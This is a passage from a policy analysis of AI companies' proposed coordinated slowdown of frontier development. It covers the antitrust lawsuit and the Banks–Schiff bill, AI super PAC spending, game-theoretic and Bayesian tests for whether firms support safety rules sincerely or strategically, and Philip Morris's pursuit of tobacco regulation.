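Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. He had been moving toward this position since July. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Altman said afterwards that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. Musk posted "Dario is right." Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*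 that Demis Hassabis also agreed within hours. Trent was unimpressed and described "frontier" as a word that works like a moat.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to take part. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, mentions his refusal and doubts that such competitive executives could hold a cartel together. His absence is also a problem for a sincere slowdown. If Meta kept going at full speed, it could win customers from the companies that slowed down and build the dangerous model they were trying to delay.

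Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, for agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

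The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and do not need to, because sincerity would not make an agreement legal.

The argument that this is a cartel is weakest on whether the companies agreed to restrict output. Altman promised to match the commitment to give evaluators access, which does not restrict output. He also expressed general support for pacing, but did not specify a speed, date or model. The weeks of joint work could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. Asking publicly whether a slowdown would be legal also makes a secret conspiracy seem less likely, though a public agreement can be just as unlawful.

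### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress already had a much smaller exemption before it. On July 23, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let AI companies share information and help one another against threats such as model theft, the use of models as weapons, and distillation by foreign adversaries. The bill would keep price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office.

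The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. PolicyRisk explains that if someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them.

The sponsors describe the bill as a way to defend models against attackers. Agreeing to train the next model more slowly, so that researchers have time to study the current one, is a different activity, and the bill would not protect companies that coordinate outside its listed risks. The bill also has commercial value, because distillation threatens sales as well as security. Its ban on boycotts limits that value, since companies could not jointly refuse to serve a challenger they disliked. Earlier in the year, senators had separately secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense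 bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

### The objections

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks the regulations would keep challengers out. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

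A cartel normally attracts newcomers who undercut the slow, expensive incumbents, but it can last if regulation keeps them out. Ferguson's argument therefore depends on how much the regulations hinder entry, and the state laws that Anthropic supported mostly exempt small developers. A license would fit his description better, as would the queue that David Sacks warned about, which could form if an agency had to decide when each leading model could advance.

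In October the Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, while Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. The administration had accepted a joint commitment at the end of September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

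Critics of corporate power also objected to the exemption request. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites her in arguing that the industry should not design its own supervision. Enforcement can punish a company for past harm and perhaps deter others, but it would do less about a danger that no company has yet caused.

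Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. He especially doubts the evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a precedent, are backed by the government's power to punish. Karpf expects that evaluators who work beside Anthropic employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

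The right to publish gives the evaluators some independence, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The legal requirement that Amodei now wants would prevent that, but it would not solve the problem of pay.

### Replies

Amodei made his main reply before most of these objections appeared. In an August post, preserved by The Code/X Archive, he said that a slowdown should exempt companies that were catching up, and that this would hurt the frontier developers' business interests.

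Suppose the leaders' models improve by 20 points a year on some scale, and a challenger 30 points behind improves at the same rate. The challenger never catches up. If the leaders agree to improve by only 10 points a year and the challenger keeps its pace, it draws level in three years. This version of the plan helps the challenger, so "moat-digging" is a poor name for it.

"Cartel" may still be a good label for an agreed slowdown that lets challengers catch up, because a cartel reduces competition among its own members. Customers could still miss out on a better model that they would have had next year if the leaders had kept racing. Once a challenger catches up, the limit presumably applies to it too, so it can join the leaders but has trouble passing them.

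In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This and his seemingly opposite statement in August can both be true if the leaders lose no ground to one another but all lose some to the companies behind them. How much they would lose depends on how close those companies are.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why it is hard to infer a company's motive from its support for the agreement. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

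| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A slows** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If company B races, company A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They therefore both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company wants a binding agreement, but neither wants to slow down first, and each would cheat if nobody was checking.

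The payoffs can come from two different situations. In the first, AI is dangerous. Each company earns a profit of 5 if both move at the same speed. If only one races, it earns 7 and the other earns 3. Each also has an expected loss from a possible catastrophe of 4 if both race, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A company that slows down moves its researchers to safety work, so it saves no money.

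In the second situation there is no danger. Each company has revenue of 5 if both move at the same speed. If only one races, its revenue is 8 and the other's is 2. Research costs 4 for a company that races and 2 for one that slows down.

| | Payoff | Dangerous AI: profit − expected loss | Harmless AI: revenue − research cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1 | 5 − 4 | 5 − 4 |
| Both slow | 3 | 5 − 2 | 5 − 2 |
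| Slows alone | 0 | 3 − 3 | 2 − 2 |
| Races alone | 4 | 7 − 3 | 8 − 4 |

The payoffs are the same whether companies want a slowdown for safety or for profit, so in either case they ask for the same agreement and the same protection against cheating. An observer who sees Anthropic and OpenAI call for a joint slowdown can infer that they expect to be better off with one, but can't tell which motive they have.

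In the first situation, the slowdown also lowers the public's risk, whereas in the second, customers get worse products and the companies keep the money they save.

The game also weakens a common argument against the companies, that they would slow down on their own if they were really afraid. In the dangerous case, a company that slows alone reduces its expected loss only from 4 to 3 and gives up 2 in profit, so a frightened company might keep racing. It would slow alone only if it cared enough about harm to other people, which these payoffs leave out.

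Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and cites his unwillingness to delay Anthropic's share sale. If AI development is dangerous, they are partly aligned, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too, and an agreement would align them further. Real companies would probably gain both from greater safety and from spending less on the race.

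### Terms that would separate the two

Congress or a regulator could test whether an agreed slowdown is a safety measure or a cartel by adding a term that removes the gain from softer competition but keeps the gain in safety. They could then see who still wants to sign.

The best candidate is a rule requiring each company to keep its total research budget at the racing level and spend on safety research whatever it saves by slowing down. In the harmless case, the payoff from slowing together would fall from 3 to 5 − 4 = 1, the same as from racing, so a company interested only in the savings would have no reason to sign. In the dangerous case, the payoff would stay at 3 because the company was already spending the money. If half the gain came from savings and half from reduced danger, the company would get 2 and would probably still sign.

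This would write Amodei's stated purpose for the extra time into the agreement. But companies could relabel ordinary research as safety work, so an outsider would have to inspect the budgets. Under the rule, companies could also still gain by raising their prices once they no longer fear being overtaken, even if they spend as much as before. The agreement should therefore not touch prices, customers or existing products, and any permission should lapse if the companies discuss them.

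Exempting challengers protects competition but is less useful as a test of motive. If challengers took 1 from each slowed leader, the payoff from slowing together would fall to 2 in both cases, and both kinds of company would still sign. If challengers took more than 2, both would refuse.

Who receives the evaluators' findings affects whether a slowdown could work as a cartel. Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's great difficulty is detecting members who cheat. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and a cartel would need the same verification. Evaluators who told each company about its rivals' training plans would help the companies enforce a cartel. If they instead reported plans only to the government and published their safety findings, violations would still come to light.

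A slowdown for safety should also have a condition for ending, such as passing a specified test of whether developers can control the model. A company that profits from the delay would prefer a vague condition or none. The ending condition is weaker evidence than the spending rule, because researchers do not yet know which test would be good enough, and a careful company might also want to leave the condition open.

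Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which could spell out terms like these. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination* notes that Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation before it asked for a waiver. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute, but it does not bind a court in a private lawsuit, so it would not fully protect the companies from suits like the one the four consumers filed.

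The government could instead set the pace itself. The speed limits in Amodei's November principles would be a step towards this. Officials had already held back individual models by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Companies that obey a legal limit need no exemption, and the limit would bind Meta as well.

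But a legal limit can reduce competition as effectively as a private agreement. The federal forest closures that protected the spotted owl raised Weyerhaeuser's profits without any agreement among timber companies. Congress would also need to write the spending rule and the condition for ending the slowdown into the law.

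## Do the opponents of AI rules form a coalition of the same kind?

Some opponents of AI rules would profit from fewer rules, and others object on principle, so Yandle's theory describes them fairly well. Two investors and a married couple have given $75 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants to prevent strict state laws. Others oppose the same laws because they value free speech or open-source software, or because they fear China will overtake the United States.

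Yandle wrote about coalitions that want a regulation, while opponents of AI rules mostly want less regulation. But their main demand is federal preemption, which is also a law and would bind fifty state legislatures. The two kinds of coalition differ more in their economics. A rule that shields a company from competition helps it by hurting its rivals, whereas the absence of a rule spares everyone a cost, including the rivals, so it is easy to explain how opponents of regulation profit.

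Critics of regulation rarely apply the theory to their own side. The R Street Institute describes safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, then recommends private governance, in which competing insurers and standards bodies would set the rules. Many AI companies would profit from that too, but the institute doesn't consider whether they might support it for that reason. One of its models for private governance is the credit-rating agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies took fees from the sellers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

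### Who profits from fewer rules

A venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies, including some that train models and others that build products on them. A state law on hiring software can therefore matter to the firm as much as a law on frontier models.

Without a rule, model developers save the cost of compliance, but they would gain more by avoiding lawsuits and delays. The developer that spends least on safety gains most, so having no rule can give it an advantage over its competitors.

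Chip makers and cloud companies sell computing power, so they profit when developers train and run more models. A law that makes developers publish safety frameworks costs these suppliers nothing, but a limit on how fast AI can advance, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, could cost them a great deal.

Judging by the published cost estimates, these donors probably want more than to save on paperwork. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given Leading the Future $50 million. Even at the highest estimate quoted earlier, $2.8 million per developer, that would pay the first-year cost of New York's RAISE Act for 17 developers, and only about five companies are at the frontier. The donors must either believe their own arguments or fear something more expensive, such as liability or the hundreds of other state bills.

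Stricter rules also have potential bootleggers outside the AI industry. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. He expects them to lobby a central AI regulator for rules that make AI less useful. Such a rule could require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. Lawyers and therapists would fit Yandle's original description closely, since they could defend the rule on public safety grounds while also benefiting from the protection of their fees.

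### The moral case

Free-speech advocates argue that a law on what an AI model may say is a law on speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which has made this argument, was founded in 1999 to defend free speech at universities, so it was not created to help AI companies. Laws that only require disclosure can face the same objection. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. The argument is weaker against a duty to report dangerous incidents to the state.

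Some defenders of open source have both principled and financial interests in the debate. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that SB 1047 would harm open-source development and academic research. She had also co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Dan Hendrycks, who supported the bill, was in a similar position because he held shares in a safety-testing company.

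Andreessen Horowitz calls the small companies it speaks for "Little Tech". Its concern for them is more convincing when it opposes state laws in general than when it opposes frontier bills. A small company that sells hiring or medical software could face a different law in every state, but the frontier laws mostly exempt small companies.

Competition with China is probably the most politically useful of these arguments, because it appeals to voters who have no opinion about AI. It also produces an alliance much like the one between the miners and the environmentalists over scrubbers. Politicians worried about China can agree with chip makers that state rules should not slow American developers. They disagree about exports, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and many of these politicians want to block those sales.

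Yandle's theory requires two distinct groups, and this is where the opponents of AI rules fit it least well. The start-ups that make a moral argument against regulation are often the same companies that would save money without it. By contrast, Encode and most other campaigners for frontier laws do not sell AI. But opponents also have independent allies, and the companies on either side can pay for campaigners. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, describes an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs "grassroots" campaigns against stricter rules and does not have to name its donors.

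### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would hold back American companies. The bill offered no federal safety standard to replace the state laws, so companies would have had fewer rules to follow overall.

The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

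The moratorium had rich supporters and a public-interest argument, so Yandle's theory suggests it had a good chance of passing. But its opponents had moral arguments that more voters cared about. Child-safety groups, musicians' organizations, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors opposed it, and Dario Amodei wrote against it. Yandle's theory does not predict which moral argument will prevail when each side has one. Peltzman's theory, which gives the general public some weight, fits this vote better.

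Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, with the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that did part of the job without Congress:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money.
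- White House advisers had to propose a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but spare some of them, including those on child safety.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after this order was issued. But the administration could still pressure individual legislators. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia then won a state Senate race in which he criticized AI super PACs and technology billionaires.

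David Sacks, who helped shape the order, was a venture capitalist, and ethics waivers let him keep some of his technology investments while he advised the president. Critics therefore have about as much reason to suspect his motives as he had to suspect Anthropic's.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Its founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. One branch, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, on Republicans. A third, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to help candidates who favor data centers. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's strategists, told Fox News that it backs candidates who see the need for "a national regulatory framework on AI". Citation Needed describes the aim as a federal framework that overrides stronger state rules,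 such as those on consumer protection and liability.

Leading the Future gets its money from very few donors. Its main committee's official filing for 2025, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.3 million in receipts. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million of this through their firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a further $25 million in February 2026.

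The network's own totals are much higher than its disclosed contributions. It told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. By April 2026 it was announcing more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to the super PACs over the whole election cycle. The remaining $59 million or more may have gone to Build American AI, or donors may have pledged it but not yet paid. Public First Action, on the other side, also keeps its donors' names private.

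Some of the advertising hardly mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", but did not refer to AI explicitly. The network did not need Baptists here, because it helped a friendly candidate win on other grounds. This is closer to Stigler's simpler exchange of votes and resources for favorable policy.

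The table shows some of the network's spending in the 2026 elections, using figures from Citation Needed and from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | What the network did | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Opposed Alex Bores | $8.2 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Supported Darline Graham, Republican | $5.2 million | Graham lost |
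| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | Supported Jesse Jackson Jr. | $1.4 million | Jackson lost |
| Montana 1st District | Supported Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Supported Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |

The defeat of Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was the network's most visible success, but the network may not have caused it. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out to Axios that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

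In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

The network's overall record looks better than this. During the primaries, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates the network had backed, with two results still to come. But many of these candidates were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that crypto and AI super PACs won races they were almost certain to win, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge suggests the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

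The November results are also a poor measure of what voters thought about AI regulation. Leading the Future spent almost two-thirds of its candidate-support money on Republicans, and most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election.

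White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the spending against Bores was largely a message to other candidates, since one new member of Congress would have had little influence. If she is right, the number of races won is a poor measure of the donors' success, because their spending could deter a legislator from proposing a bill even in a year when their candidates lost.

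### Is lobbying for weaker rules more common?

AI companies probably lobby for weaker rules more often than for stricter ones, although the evidence comes from interviews and scattered cases, not a count. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. They named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems politicians discuss, as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

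This is nearly the opposite of what the moat theory predicts. Interviews can also reveal private meetings that leave no public record. But the study reports what 17 people believed, and people who work on AI policy may notice lobbying that defeats their proposals more than lobbying that helps them.

Ball reached a similar view, although he is skeptical of a central AI regulator and takes capture seriously. He wrote that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". His only support is a footnote about how Amazon used existing antitrust law to its advantage, so this is an informed opinion and not a finding. It carries some weight because it does not help his case against a central regulator. He also has a proposal that companies might like, under which private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certified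 developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Companies can use safety work to argue for weaker rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies present technical measures to regulators. Encryption and synthetic data can help a company argue that its handling of data falls outside existing privacy law. Companies can also use safety evaluations and alignment methods to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A plausible example is OpenAI's request that California accept a European code or a federal testing agreement in place of SB 53's duties. The paper does not measure how often companies make such arguments or whether the arguments persuade legislators. Voluntary safety work can also lead to stricter rules, as it did with SB 53.

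For the largest recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the public comments on 40 federal requests for information and proposed rules about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

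Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those of any other kind of organization, the opposite of what we would expect if companies captured regulators by flooding them with such evidence. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited laws and government documents especially often, so companies may leave formal legal arguments to the associations that represent them. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

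Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture AI policy. That seems right, but the study did not record whether a comment asked for stricter or weaker rules, so we can't tell from it which way companies were pushing. A short letter from a company that regulators already know may also matter more than a long one full of footnotes. And agencies don't necessarily act on what they read. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

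Lobbying disclosures have the same gap, because federal forms require a company to name the issues and bills it lobbied on, but not to say whether it wanted a bill to pass, fail or change. The reported totals therefore can't be divided into spending for and against AI rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million in federal lobbying expenses for 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta disclosed about $26 million for 2025, on all subjects. The Brockmans' election gifts alone were about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year.

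Much of the AI money spent on elections has supported regulation. By late June 2026, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and groups that wanted lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Over the whole cycle, the two opposing networks spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent $37.3 million of that, slightly less than half. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides also spent money on state races.

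The main evidence that lobbying for weaker rules is more common is therefore what companies have done with particular bills. Most large developers fought SB 1047, and OpenAI asked for lighter duties in Europe. When developers supported new duties, as in Illinois, those duties were usually close to what they already did. A count of public positions would probably understate the lobbying for weaker rules, because a company can praise a bill in public and leave its trade association to ask for amendments that weaken it.

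## How can sincere support be told from strategic support?

A company may support a safety rule because it believes in the rule, because it profits from it, or for both reasons. Its support is *sincere* if it would back the rule even without a competitive gain, and *strategic* if it would withdraw its support without that gain. Outsiders rarely see what a company would do without the gain, so they have to infer it from behavior other than the support itself.

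Many companies have both sincere and strategic motives. Suppose a safety rule costs a company $30 million and brings it $20 million in extra profit from its rivals' customers. Suppose also that its managers would pay up to $15 million for the added safety. The two benefits total $35 million, so the company supports the rule, but it would stop if either benefit disappeared. By the definition above, its support is strategic, even though its managers are telling the truth when they say they worry about safety.

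### Six tests of motive

A company that expects a rule to cost it more than its competitors probably doesn't support the rule in order to hurt them. But it may have already paid most of the cost of complying. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) objects that large developers already do everything on the list of rules OpenAI requested that September, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The company's additional cost should therefore be compared with that of the companies it really competes with, since a rule that spares every start-up can still hurt another large developer.

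Legislators can test support for a rule by amending it to remove the suspected gain and seeing who still wants it. If they think the rule would burden small rivals, they can exempt those rivals or pay for their compliance. This test comes closest to the definition of sincere support, but a strategic company can pass it by accepting an exemption for firms that never threatened it, or an amendment that it expects a later committee to delete. A sincere company can also fail, because someone who fears that AI will help terrorists make a virus has a good reason to refuse an exemption for small developers.

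One test is whether a company's private lobbying matches its public statements. The evidence usually comes late, from leaks, lawsuits or requests for official records, as it did with OpenAI's paper to European officials. A company can also leave awkward requests to a trade association or to executives who make personal donations. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's praise for state laws with the fact that its president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund a super PAC that wants to preempt such laws. The money is Brockman's, not OpenAI's, so the contrast is better evidence about him than about the company.

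One test is whether a company keeps its position when circumstances change. This test is most useful when the company's interest reverses but the evidence of danger stays the same. If its position reverses too, its interest was probably the reason for it. The company's old testimony can be compared with what it says now, though it may keep a slogan and change the details. Honest people also change their minds when they learn something, so it matters whether the change followed new evidence or an election.

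If a company first adopts the rule alone, it pays the cost without imposing it on anyone else. This is good evidence of sincerity unless the rule is cheap, easy to drop, or about to become compulsory. A company that waits for others may still be sincere. In the two-company game described earlier, even a company that feared a catastrophe could do better by racing than by slowing down alone.

An analyst can compare a company's share price with the rest of the market on a day when a rule unexpectedly becomes more likely to pass. If a leading company's shares rise and its rivals' fall, investors probably expect the rule to hurt the rivals. If all of them rise, investors may expect customers to trust AI more, or may be relieved to avoid a stricter rule. Share prices are hard to fake, but they reflect a rule's expected effect, not a company's motive for supporting it, since a sincere company can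 profit too.

The share-price test has also worked badly for AI laws so far. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other products, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. A $20 million cost is about 0.001 percent of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value on its first day of trading, which is too small to detect among ordinary daily price movements.

### When an act is informative

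Economists call a costly act that reveals a hidden quality a signal. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with a model of education, in which a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the worker learned nothing useful. For companies that support a safety rule, an act separates the sincere from the strategic only if:

gain to a strategic company < cost of the act ≤ the most a sincere company would bear

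Suppose a strategic company would gain $20 million if legislators believed it was sincere and passed its rule, while a sincere company would accept a cost of up to $50 million to get the same rule. Both companies would be willing to take an action that costs $10 million, so legislators could not use it to tell them apart. Neither would take one that costs $60 million. Only the sincere company would take one that costs $30 million, so legislators could infer from it that the company is sincere.

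If the strategic company's gain from appearing sincere rises to $80 million, no act can distinguish it from the sincere company. The act would have to cost more than $80 million to deter the strategic company, and the sincere company will not pay more than $50 million. A company's gestures therefore become harder to interpret as its reputation becomes more valuable.

The act may also burden a strategic company more than a sincere one. Letting in outside evaluators who can publish their findings is a small expense for a company that keeps its safety promises, but a serious risk for one that doesn't. Such an act can distinguish the two even if the sincere company pays very little.

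Publicly supporting a strict bill often costs a company less than it seems to, because the company pays only if the bill passes. If a law would cost the company $100 million but has a 2 percent chance of passing, and the company's support hardly affects that chance, the endorsement costs it almost nothing.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence. The odds that a company is sincere, after a new piece of evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

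probability of the evidence if the company is sincere ÷ probability if it is strategic

The probabilities in the table are invented. The example assumes that every company is either sincere or strategic, and it starts from even odds. The second row applies to companies that already support the rule.

| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Ratio | Belief that the company is sincere |
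|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| It supports the rule | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| It accepts an exemption for rivals | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 80% |

Support moves the belief by only three points because a strategic company would probably have supported the rule too. Accepting the exemption matters much more because few strategic companies would do it. If the company had refused the exemption, the ratio would have been 30 ÷ 80, and the belief would have fallen from 53 to about 30 percent.

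The answer also depends on how likely one thought it was that the company was sincere before seeing the evidence. A skeptic who starts at 20 percent ends at about 50 percent after the same two pieces of evidence. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about everything a company has done and still disagree about its motive.

Related evidence is easy to count twice. Suppose the company accepts the exemption and its chief executive praises it in an interview. Someone who treats the interview as new evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by 3.5 again and reaches 93 percent. But once a company has accepted an exemption, nearly any chief executive would praise it. If 95 percent of sincere executives and 90 percent of strategic ones would do so, the belief rises only from 80 to 81 percent. The same mistake can work against a company, for instance when ten critics repeat one leaked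 document and each is counted as separate evidence.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

Companies' internal papers would be a good check on these tests, but they rarely become public. Philip Morris's did because a 1998 legal settlement led to the release of American tobacco companies' files. In *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 of these documents to find out why the company, then the largest in its industry, began to support regulation.

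In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no such power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began calling for FDA regulation. In a letter to legislators, the company acknowledged that its critics doubted its motives and said it simply wanted more stable and predictable policy.

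Philip Morris had tested explanations like this one on 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, gave the board a somewhat different explanation, that regulation was part of a plan to make the company look normal and legitimate. In the company's polling, 50 percent of adults viewed it unfavorably, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. The company also expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to pass a milder law than a later Democratic one would.

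The amendment test would have shown that the company's support for regulation depended on keeping a federal preemption clause, a condition it left out of its published paper on the regulation it wanted. The clause stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had also used it to block some lawsuits against the industry. In early 2000, Senator Bill Frist's staff were drafting a bill that would have repealed the clause. The company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told colleagues he had warned Frist's staff that "we would do everything in our power to kill this bill".

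Comparing private lobbying with public statements would also have worked, although Philip Morris was, unexpectedly, hiding support for a bill rather than opposition to it. Parrish told *The Washington Post* in 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it. Yet its public relations firm seems to have prepared talking points for the bill's author, Representative Tom Davis, and a letter seeking co-sponsors. The company feared that open support would make it seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

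Other tobacco companies opposed the Davis and Frist bills. A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition kept the effort from looking pro-tobacco. Salop and Scheffman's theory also predicts that rivals would oppose a rule that favored the market leader, so their opposition doesn't show that Philip Morris was making a sacrifice for the public. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market.

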